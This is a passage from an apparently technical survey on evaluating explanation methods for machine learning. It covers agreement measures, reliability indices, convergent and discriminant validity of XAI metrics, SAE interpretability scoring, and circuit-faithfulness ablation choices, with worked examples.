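The simplest measure of agreement is top-*k* overlap, the share of the *k* most important features that two explanations have in common. Suppose two methods explain a classifier's rating of "The plot drags but the acting shines":

| Word | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 7 | 0.03 | 6 |
| plot | 0.10 | 4 | 0.05 | 5 |
| drags | −0.30 | 2 | −0.10 | 4 |
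| but | 0.08 | 5 | 0.20 | 3 |
| the | 0.02 | 6 | 0.01 | 7 |
| acting | 0.15 | 3 | 0.35 | 2 |
| shines | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |

The ranks ignore the sign. The top-three lists from A and B share "shines" and "acting", so the overlap is 2/3 = 0.67. If B's ranking were random, each of A's top three words would have a 3/7 chance of being in B's top three, so the expected overlap is *k*/*n* = 0.43. Random rankings would share at least two words 37 per cent of the time, so this one sentence is weak evidence of agreement. At *k* = 5 the overlap is 1, but random rankings would average 0.71.

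Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. With *d* as the difference between a word's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{7 \times 48} = 0.79$$

Chance gives 0 here whatever the number of features, so rank correlations are easier to compare between datasets.

Krishna, Han and colleagues made such measures standard in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree. They also compared six methods on two tabular datasets, a set of news texts, and a set of photographs. One of the tabular datasets, about criminal defendants, has seven features, and they measured the overlap between the methods' top five. Any two lists of five out of seven features share at least three, so the overlap can't fall below 0.6, and the fairly high values they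 report mean little. For the news texts, they used the top 11 words, a quarter of an average text, so the overlap expected by chance is about 0.25. Plain gradients and gradient × input reached 0.61, well above chance.

On the tabular data, methods that calculate similar things agreed. Plain gradients agreed with their smoothed version, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. We can use this pattern to identify related methods, but not to determine which methods are right.

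Related methods can agree because they share a flaw. Suppose a credit model computes risk as 0.7(1 − *s*) + 0.2*d*, where *s* is savings and *d* is debt, and an applicant has *s* = 0 and *d* = 1. Gradient × input gives savings a relevance of −0.7 × 0 = 0 and debt 0.2. Integrated Gradients with a reference input of zeros gives the same numbers. Both methods assign relevance only to debt, although raising *s* to 1 would lower the risk by 0.7 and reducing *d* to 0 would lower it by only 0.2. The plain gradient ranks savings first, but a majority vote among the three methods would rank debt first.

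Krishna and colleagues also asked how people settle disagreements between explanations. Of the 14 people who reported meeting the problem at work, 12 used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, which is the source of the study's headline figure of 86 per cent. When shown conflicting explanations, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time and gradient × input 7.0 per cent, often because of a method's reputation.

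*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to a model's training objective. Agreement can then rise without any change to the methods, so higher agreement is not evidence that the methods have become more accurate.

### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, combine several kinds of stability in one framework. They define drift Δ as the average distance between explanations before and after a small change, and convert it into an index between 0 and 1:

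$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

Separate versions cover noise in the input, redundant features, successive training checkpoints, consecutive time steps and shifts in the data. The main comparison uses EEG brain recordings, movement-sensor data and Norwegian electricity demand, with ten random seeds.

The index detected random explanations when the input was noisy. On EEG data, drift was 7.07 for random explanations and at most 1.00 for the four standard methods: Integrated Gradients, SHAP, DeepLIFT and permutation importance. But three of those four had drifts between 0.9964 and 0.9976, and the table gives no margins of error, so there is no evidence that the index separates those three.

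Across time steps, the random explanations had the lowest drift of the five on all three datasets. On EEG data, their drift was 0.0042, against 0.0236 for Integrated Gradients, so they got the better index (0.996 against 0.977). Independent random explanations should change a lot from one step to the next, so the researchers may have reused the same random values or calculated this drift differently. One drift for SHAP is −0.29, but an average distance can't be negative. The researchers' preferred method, MCIR, has a drift of 0 throughout, but according to a note this is true "by construction", so its perfect score isn't a test result.

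Another experiment compares the time-step index with usefulness, measured by how well a simple model predicts from the features that each explanation ranks highest:

| Explanation | Index | *R*² from top features |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| Average attribution | 1.000 | 0.23 |
| Based on the label only | 0.630 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.87 |

Here the most useful explanation has the lowest index. Sengupta and colleagues accept that reliability isn't sufficient and propose combining it with a minimum level of usefulness. They still call reliability necessary, which is too strong for this version of the index, because an explanation may have to change over time as the model's reasons change.

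### Evaluation cards

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* proposes that every paper introducing a metric should include a standard form describing it. One field, "gaming risk", asks how a method could score well without improving the property in question. Another, "validation evidence", asks for analyses of sensitivity and stability and for correlations with related metrics. For max-sensitivity, useful entries might be:

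- **Gaming risk:** return the same map for every input, blur the map, or shrink all its values.
- **Validation evidence:** scores for a constant map, an edge detector and freshly drawn noise, and the variation between repeated runs with new perturbations.

The template doesn't name such controls, so authors could fill in the evidence field without them. It also has no field for whether a high or a low score is good. This causes confusion in the paper's example, the area under a deletion curve. According to the card, a method could get a "high" score by choosing features whose removal makes the input look unnatural, so that confidence drops. But a faster drop makes the area smaller, so the score would be low.

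The proposal relies on authors to describe the weaknesses of their own metrics, and the paper reports no test of whether they would. It suggests adding the cards to existing conference checklists, starting with workshops. Since the cards are meant for new metrics, someone would also have to write them for older ones such as max-sensitivity. Reviewers could begin by asking for a constant explanation's score, which takes almost no computation to produce.

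## Whether metrics of one property agree, and metrics of different properties differ

An evaluation card should include a new metric's correlation with related metrics, but this correlation is hard to interpret by itself. Two faithfulness metrics may agree because both measure faithfulness, or only because both replace deleted pixels with grey. If they disagree, one may be mostly noise, or they may measure different things. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests and developed tools to address it.

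### Convergent and discriminant validity

Metrics of one property have convergent validity if their scores correlate with each other. They have discriminant validity if they correlate more strongly with each other than with metrics of other properties. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a new test needs both.

Campbell and Fiske treat the difference between reliability and validity as a matter of degree. Agreement between two ways of measuring the same thing is evidence of reliability if the methods are very similar, and of validity if they are very different. If a researcher scores the same heatmaps twice, with new random deletions each time, the correlation between the scores is a reliability. The correlation between a deletion metric and one that deletes nothing is more informative about validity.

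Every test combines a trait with a procedure for measuring it, and both affect the scores. For explanation metrics, the trait is a property such as faithfulness. Campbell and Fiske call the procedure a "method", but "technique" avoids confusion with explanation methods. To separate the effect of the property from that of the technique, a researcher measures at least two properties with at least two techniques each and puts all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

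In one of their examples, a high correlation between two attitudes seems to come mostly from measuring both by interview. When 57 people were interviewed, their attitudes towards their father and their boss had a correlation of 0.64, which could be mistaken for evidence of a general attitude to authority. The correlations were only 0.19 and 0.08 when an interview measured one attitude and a checklist measured the other. The interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss also did not agree (−0.10).

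### Reading a small matrix

Suppose a researcher measures the faithfulness and stability of many explanation methods, each with two techniques. The deletion metric of faithfulness removes the top-ranked words and records the drop in the model's confidence. The deletion metric of stability removes an unimportant word and records how little the explanation changes. The other two metrics add noise to the input. One checks whether the explanation predicts the change in output, as infidelity does, and the other checks how little the explanation changes, as max-sensitivity does. All four scores run from worse to better. Here are some invented correlations, with reliabilities in brackets:

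| | Faithfulness, deletion | Stability, deletion | Faithfulness, noise | Stability, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, deletion | (0.80) | | | |
| Stability, deletion | 0.55 | (0.75) | | |
| Faithfulness, noise | 0.40 | 0.15 | (0.70) | |
| Stability, noise | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.35 | (0.85) |

Campbell and Fiske read such a table in four steps:

1. Measures of the same property by different techniques should correlate clearly above zero. Here the values are 0.40 for faithfulness and 0.45 for stability, so there is some convergent validity.
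2. These values should be higher than the correlations between metrics that share neither property nor technique. Those are 0.15 and 0.12, so the metrics pass.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different properties measured by the same technique. The noise metrics pass, because 0.40 and 0.45 are above 0.35. The deletion metrics fail, because they correlate at 0.55 with each other.
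4. The correlations between properties should follow the same pattern whichever techniques are used. Checking this takes at least three properties, because two properties give only one correlation per pair of techniques.

The deletion metric of faithfulness correlates more strongly with a deletion metric of stability than with another metric of faithfulness. Metrics of faithfulness and stability correlate at about 0.14 when they use different techniques and 0.55 when both delete words, so most of the 0.55 comes from the shared technique. A researcher who had only the two deletion metrics could easily have concluded that faithful explanations tend to be stable.

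### Two metrics that delete in the same way

Two metrics that share a technique can correlate even if they measure unrelated properties. Suppose that 30 per cent of the variance in each metric comes from the property it is meant to measure, 20 per cent from independent noise, and 50 per cent from a shared source, which is how strongly the network reacts to the grey patches that replace deleted pixels. The correlation between the metrics is then 0.50. The shared variance could arise because some explanation methods produce compact maps. Deleting the pixels in a compact map leaves one large grey square, which may disrupt the network more than scattered grey dots, so both metrics would give compact maps higher scores.

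Blurring pixels in the second metric, instead of covering them with grey patches, would test whether the patches cause the correlation of 0.50. If they do, and the network's reaction to blur is unrelated to its reaction to grey, the correlation would fall to zero. If it stayed at 0.50, the patches could not be the cause.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, applied 14 metrics to nine explanation methods and three dummy methods, such as random maps. Some metrics were highly correlated, which they take as a sign of possible redundancy. They also found that the choice of replacement value had a large effect on the scores. Two metrics may therefore look redundant partly because they use the same replacement value.

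### Correcting for noise

Noise has the opposite effect and makes metrics look less related than they are. If the noise in two metrics is independent, it adds to the variance of each but not to their covariance, so it lowers the correlation. The correction for attenuation reverses this:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{12}}{\sqrt{r_{11}\,r_{22}}}$$

Here $r_{12}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ are the two reliabilities. Suppose two metrics have an observed correlation of 0.30 and reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. The corrected correlation is 0.30/√0.20 = 0.30/0.447 = 0.67. Even if both metrics measured exactly the same thing, their observed correlation would average only 0.447, so much of the apparent disagreement at 0.30 could be noise.

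The correction can mislead because it assumes that the two metrics' errors are independent. If both metrics delete the same random sets of pixels, an unlucky set affects both, and the correction inflates a correlation that was already too high. The correction also removes only the effect of random noise, so any correlation due to a shared technique remains. In the invented matrix, it raises the correlation between the two deletion metrics from 0.55 to 0.55/√(0.80 × 0.75) = 0.71, which makes faithfulness and stability look even more alike.

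The reliabilities must also be for the same scores that the researcher correlated. For example, 0.4 and 0.5 might be the reliabilities for single images, while 0.30 is the correlation between averages over 100 images. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the averages have reliabilities of about 0.99, so the corrected correlation is still 0.30. Noise from the choice of images therefore can't explain weak correlations between benchmark averages over thousands of inputs.

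With few explanation methods, the result is also very uncertain. For 20 methods, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.66. Dividing both ends by 0.447 gives −0.37 to 1.47, which covers more than two thirds of the possible range and extends past the maximum correlation of 1.

### Faithfulness metrics in DocXEval

The most extensive recent comparison of this kind is *DocXEval*, which covers 13 explanation methods, four models that read documents, and eight datasets. It reports rank correlations between metrics across all these combinations. Five faithfulness metrics correlate strongly:

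- AOPC
- the area between the curves for deleting the most and the least relevant features first
- Faithfulness Estimate
- Faithfulness Correlation
- sufficiency

Sensitivity-n correlates moderately with the other faithfulness metrics, at about 0.5 to 0.65. This is much better agreement than Tomsett and colleagues or Gevaert and colleagues found for images.

Infidelity and monotonicity don't correlate with any of the other metrics. They also fail to separate the 13 explanation methods, since a single bar joins all or nearly all of them in the critical-difference diagrams. Monotonicity is 1 if the model's output moves in the same direction at every deletion step and 0 otherwise. Even a tiny fluctuation makes it 0, and it was 0 most of the time. Infidelity was nearly identical for every method except the two based on attention.

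These two metrics could not have correlated strongly with any other metric, so the result doesn't show that they measure a different property. If a metric's reliability is 0.02, its correlation with a metric of reliability 0.90 will be at most about 0.13, even if both measure the same thing. *DocXEval* calls both metrics unreliable, which is fair for this setting. But infidelity can work better on tabular data, where Selbæk and Hammer found a correlation of 0.433 between infidelity and their own metric when they compared explanations of the same model on the same dataset.

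When Selbæk and Hammer pooled all models and datasets, that correlation fell to 0.120, while the one for Faithfulness Correlation rose from 0.452 to 0.628. A pooled correlation reflects both whether the metrics rank explanations of one model alike and whether they give high scores to the same models and datasets. Only the first matters to someone choosing an explanation method. Selbæk and Hammer also acknowledge that their design can't show why a correlation is low.

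The strong correlations in *DocXEval* may be partly because all five metrics replace features with the same values and group the features in the same way. Occlusion and feature ablation, which did particularly well on faithfulness, compute their explanations from the same replacements. Infidelity is the only faithfulness metric in the study that adds noise instead. Recalculating the correlations without occlusion and feature ablation, or with different replacement values for some of the metrics, would show how much agreement remains.

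The complexity metrics may have the same problem. Three of them use only the explanation's scores, and they correlate with each other at about 0.54 to 0.66. The fourth, effective complexity, also deletes parts of the input and hardly correlates with the other three. It may correlate better with the faithfulness metrics that delete inputs, but *DocXEval* reports correlations only within each category, so it provides evidence of convergent validity but not of discriminant validity.

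### Scores of SAE features and human judgment

Autointerpretability scores are meant to show how well people would understand a feature, so human judgment is a natural standard for them. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) use an intruder test that needs no written descriptions. The judge sees five short passages with some tokens marked. Four activate the feature, and the judge has to find the one that doesn't. Guessing gives an accuracy of 20 per cent.

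The two researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from SAEs for a small language model, SmolLM2, and were right 65 per cent of the time. They compared these results with the same test done by the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5, with fuzzing and detection, and with a cheap score from an embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector. The embedding score is high if activating passages have similar vectors. The correlations were:

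| | Embedding | Intruder, language model | Intruder, people | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder, language model | 0.51 | | | |
| Intruder, people | 0.48 | 0.84 | | |
| Fuzzing | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | |
| Detection | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The language model's scores correlate with human judgment much more strongly than the embedding scores do (0.84 against 0.48). With 56 features, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are 0.74 to 0.90 and 0.25 to 0.66, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

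The 0.84 may be close to the highest value any scorer could reach. People saw only 10 to 20 prompts per feature, and with 15 prompts, a true accuracy of 0.65 would produce scores with a standard deviation of 0.12. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87. But because the language model and the people did the same task with the same kind of passages, 0.84 is closer to a measure of reliability than the other values in that column.

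The task may also explain why fuzzing matches human scores better than detection does (0.69 against 0.50). Fuzzing and the intruder test both mark tokens, while detection requires a judgment about the whole passage. Detection correlates better with the embedding score, which also depends on the whole passage, than with the human scores. Researchers could check whether fuzzing is the better measure of human understanding by comparing both scores with a human test that marks no tokens.

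Language models agreed with each other slightly more than with people. Correlations among the four larger models ranged from 0.85 to 0.91, while their correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.84. Shared mistakes could explain this, but so could the human scores being noisier, since people saw fewer prompts per feature than the 100 the models saw.

Correcting the table for noise would be useful, but reliabilities from another study can't be used for this. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the reliabilities of detection and fuzzing for one language model were 0.18 and 0.35 when the text sample changed. Correcting with those values would raise the correlation between detection and fuzzing from 0.71 to 2.8, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The studies used different features, numbers of passages and kinds of reliability.

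Researchers can also tune a metric to agree with another. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) scores an SAE without using a language model as judge. Its first score comes from the feature whose average activity differs most between two contrasting stories about the same subject. Its second score measures how far activity on the subject departs from the overall average. Across 48 SAEs, the sum of the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with SAEBench's interpretability scores. Gulko and colleagues raised this to 0.71 by subtracting a penalty based on the SAE's sparsity, with a weight chosen to maximise the agreement.

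The 0.71 is not an independent test, because the weight was chosen using the same 48 SAEs. One adjustable weight is unlikely to fit much noise, so a similar value might well hold for new SAEs. But the comparison doesn't include sparsity by itself. If sparsity alone correlated at 0.6 with SAEBench's scores, for example, the stories would add little.

### The missing study

No published study seems to have applied a full multitrait-multimethod matrix or a factor analysis to automatic explanation metrics. Hedström and colleagues compared correlations within and between categories of metrics, but they correlated the metrics' responses to perturbation, not the scores the metrics give to explanations.

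The nearest work, *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), proposes both tools for metrics that grade machine-written text. Factor analysis looks for a few unseen quantities that would explain the correlations between many scores. If faithfulness and stability metrics are valid, it should find one factor for each property. If it instead found one factor for deletion metrics and another for noise metrics, the scores would depend more on the measurement technique than on the property.

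*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) analysed 996 sets of people's ratings of explanations on six qualities, including cognitive load. Questions about the same quality correlated well, so convergent validity was acceptable, but discriminant validity was not. Discriminant validity was tested with the heterotrait–monotrait ratio, which divides the average correlation between questions about two different qualities by the typical correlation between questions about the same quality. For example, correlations of 0.68 and 0.75 give a ratio of 0.91. Many pairs of qualities exceeded the common limit of 0.85 or 0.90.

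The researchers kept the six qualities separate because earlier work treats them as distinct and useful. That may be right in theory, but we can't tell from these ratings whether an explanation did well on one quality and badly on another. People may have answered every question from one overall impression. Campbell and Fiske cite a classic case of this halo effect, in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63.

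A study of automatic metrics would need at least three properties, two or more techniques for measuring each, and many more explanation methods than the few usually included. It could follow *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, which applies the original comparisons to correlations from a statistical model of the measurements. Earlier attempts to estimate properties and techniques together often failed to reach a solution, and researchers never agreed on which version to use.

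### Whether low correlations mean bad measurement

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* notes that researchers rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics. Those who do interpret them often conclude that the metrics are bad. Their argument has four premises:

1. The metrics are all meant to measure faithfulness.
2. Faithfulness is a single quantity.
3. Good measures of a single quantity correlate strongly.
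4. These metrics correlate weakly.

At least some of the metrics are therefore not good measures of faithfulness. Most of the papers that introduce them say they are meant to measure it.

Correlations between metrics were weak in the early image studies but strong for most of the metrics in *DocXEval*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that researchers should use several metrics and report where they disagree.

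Good metrics correlate strongly only if the things they score differ enough. The SAEBench metrics, for example, agreed much less on Chanin's four nearly identical SAEs than on the four very different ones.

Shanklin and colleagues reject the premise that faithfulness is a single quantity. They argue that most disagreement between faithfulness metrics arises because people share an idea of faithfulness that is too general to measure, and fill in the details differently. They also distinguish two other possible sources of disagreement: people may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or they may agree on exactly what to measure but make errors in measuring it.

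Their account breaks each metric into three choices:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\ell(\omega)]$$

- **Comparison (ν):** which altered inputs to run through the model.
- **Assessment (ℓ):** which response from the model counts in favour of the explanation *e*.
- **Aggregation (𝒜):** how to combine the results, usually by averaging.

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's score drops when the selected words are removed from the input, and a large drop counts in the explanation's favour. Sufficiency measures the score on the selected words alone, and a high score counts in the explanation's favour. Faithfulness Correlation aggregates by correlation instead of averaging. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

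### A reversal without noise

They also prove that such metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders without any measurement error. Take a model with four features that gives a score of 20 when all are present, and compare two explanations that each name two features:

| Features named | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
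|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 19 |

Sufficiency ranks the first explanation higher, because features 2 and 3 alone preserve more of the score. Comprehensiveness ranks the second higher, because removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score more. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score. A third explanation gives the exact drop in score from deleting each feature on its own, and ranks features 1 and 2 highest. Its infidelity is a perfect 0, but it does worse than the other two on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

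The choice between such metrics depends on what the explanation is meant to show. A list of two features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. To decide which is meant, Shanklin and colleagues look at how people will use the explanation. Their main example is the notice that a US lender must send to a rejected applicant.

Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One proposed procedure divides the joint effect equally, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. The notice is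 accurate about each factor's share of responsibility, but it gives an applicant whose credit use was recorded wrongly no reason to check that record.

### How far the argument goes

The proof shows that sound metrics can disagree, but not how often they do. In *DocXEval*, sufficiency and AOPC correlate strongly, even though they differ in much the same way as sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Either the difference rarely matters for those models or the shared replacement values hide it.

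Shanklin and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that measurement error can't explain the differences, because their framework reproduces each metric exactly. But the framework could reproduce a deletion metric with a badly chosen replacement colour just as exactly, which would show what the metric computes but not that anyone has a reason to measure it. They partly accept this point, allowing that the choice of replacement may be either a real choice about meaning or a source of error.

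A low correlation between two metrics doesn't by itself show that they measure different properties, since a metric that returned random numbers would also have low correlations with others. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) introduces a metric for whether a language model really uses its written reasoning. In a small test with one model, the new metric's correlations with older metrics ranged from about 0.10 to 0.30. According to the paper, these low values confirm that the new metric captures a complementary signal. To support that claim, the researchers would need to show that the metric gives repeatable scores and predicts something that the older ones don't.

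### Circuits and the choice of ablation

Circuits are a hard case because some disagreements between circuit scores arise from measuring different things, while others look like error. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) studies a circuit that earlier researchers found by hand in GPT-2 for sentences like the one in which Tom hands Ann the book. Those researchers replaced all activations outside the circuit with averages, an operation called ablation. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's margin in favour of the right name.

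Miller and colleagues varied the ablation procedure. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole components, the median score rose well above 100 per cent. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of an average, and when they ablated at every position in the text instead of only the positions that the circuit leaves out.

One of these choices, whether to remove connections or whole components, has a right answer. The original researchers described their circuit as a set of connections, so a test that removes whole components doesn't match their claim. Miller and colleagues recommend testing connections in such cases.

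Other choices change what the metric measures. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny model built to output the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One connection carries information that the model uses only to locate each character. If a researcher sets the connection to zero, the model loses this information and fails, so the connection belongs in the circuit. If the researcher instead copies in the activation from another text, it carries the same position information and the output doesn't change, so the connection doesn't belong. Both answers are correct, because only the first circuit is meant to include how the model tracks position.

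An earlier study had overlooked this difference. It defined the correct circuit by setting connections to zero but searched for it with algorithms that copied activations from other texts. None of its three algorithms fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections, then compared the results of all three with the circuit defined by copying activations. All three recovered that circuit perfectly, so much of the apparent failure came from defining the circuit with one method and searching for it with another.

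Some of the variation in the GPT-2 scores is hard to defend as a difference in what the scores mean. Scores rose steadily as more prompts went into the average that replaced the activations. A small sample just gives a poor estimate of that average, since how the circuit performs with an average from only seven prompts is of no interest in itself.

The score also depended on whether the percentage was calculated from the total margins or calculated for each prompt and then averaged. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The totals give 5/5 = 100 per cent. The percentages for the two prompts are 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Both methods are legitimate, but the second is very sensitive to prompts on which the full model's margin is close to zero. On a few prompts, the circuit's score was in the tens of thousands of per cent.

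### Telling error from a different question

Researchers can run several checks when two metrics disagree:

| Check | Expected result if the cause is error | Expected result if the questions differ |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the scoring many times and average | Disagreement shrinks if the error is random | Disagreement remains |
| Change a detail that neither question mentions | At least one metric changes its ranking | Both rankings stay the same |
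| Build a model for which both answers are known | At least one metric gets its own answer wrong | Each metric gets its own answer right |
| Predict in advance where the metrics should conflict | Conflicts occur elsewhere too | Conflicts occur mainly where predicted |

Repetition alone is not enough, because averaging does not remove systematic bias. The known-answer check is stronger. The model that counts "x" characters passes it, because each type of ablation identifies the circuit that it defines.

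Sufficiency and comprehensiveness would suit the last two checks. When two words are redundant, as in "A superb and moving film", an explanation that names one of them does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness. If it instead takes both words to raise the classifier's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, an explanation that names only one has a sufficiency of 0.4, which is poor, and a comprehensiveness of 0.4, which is as high as possible. Researchers could train networks on data with redundant words and on data where both words are necessary, then see whether the two metrics conflict in these ways. Conflicts that don't follow the redundancy in the data would point to error.

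Whether a detail of a metric matters depends on what the metric is used for. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, SHAP overtook gradient × input. For someone who wants to know which pixels the network relied on, the colour is irrelevant, so the reversal is error. The replacement values do matter to a rejected loan applicant, because the notice should explain why the lender refused this application when it approved others. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the comparison should therefore be with an applicant who only just qualified, and a metric that used the average applicant instead would make the wrong comparison for the notice.
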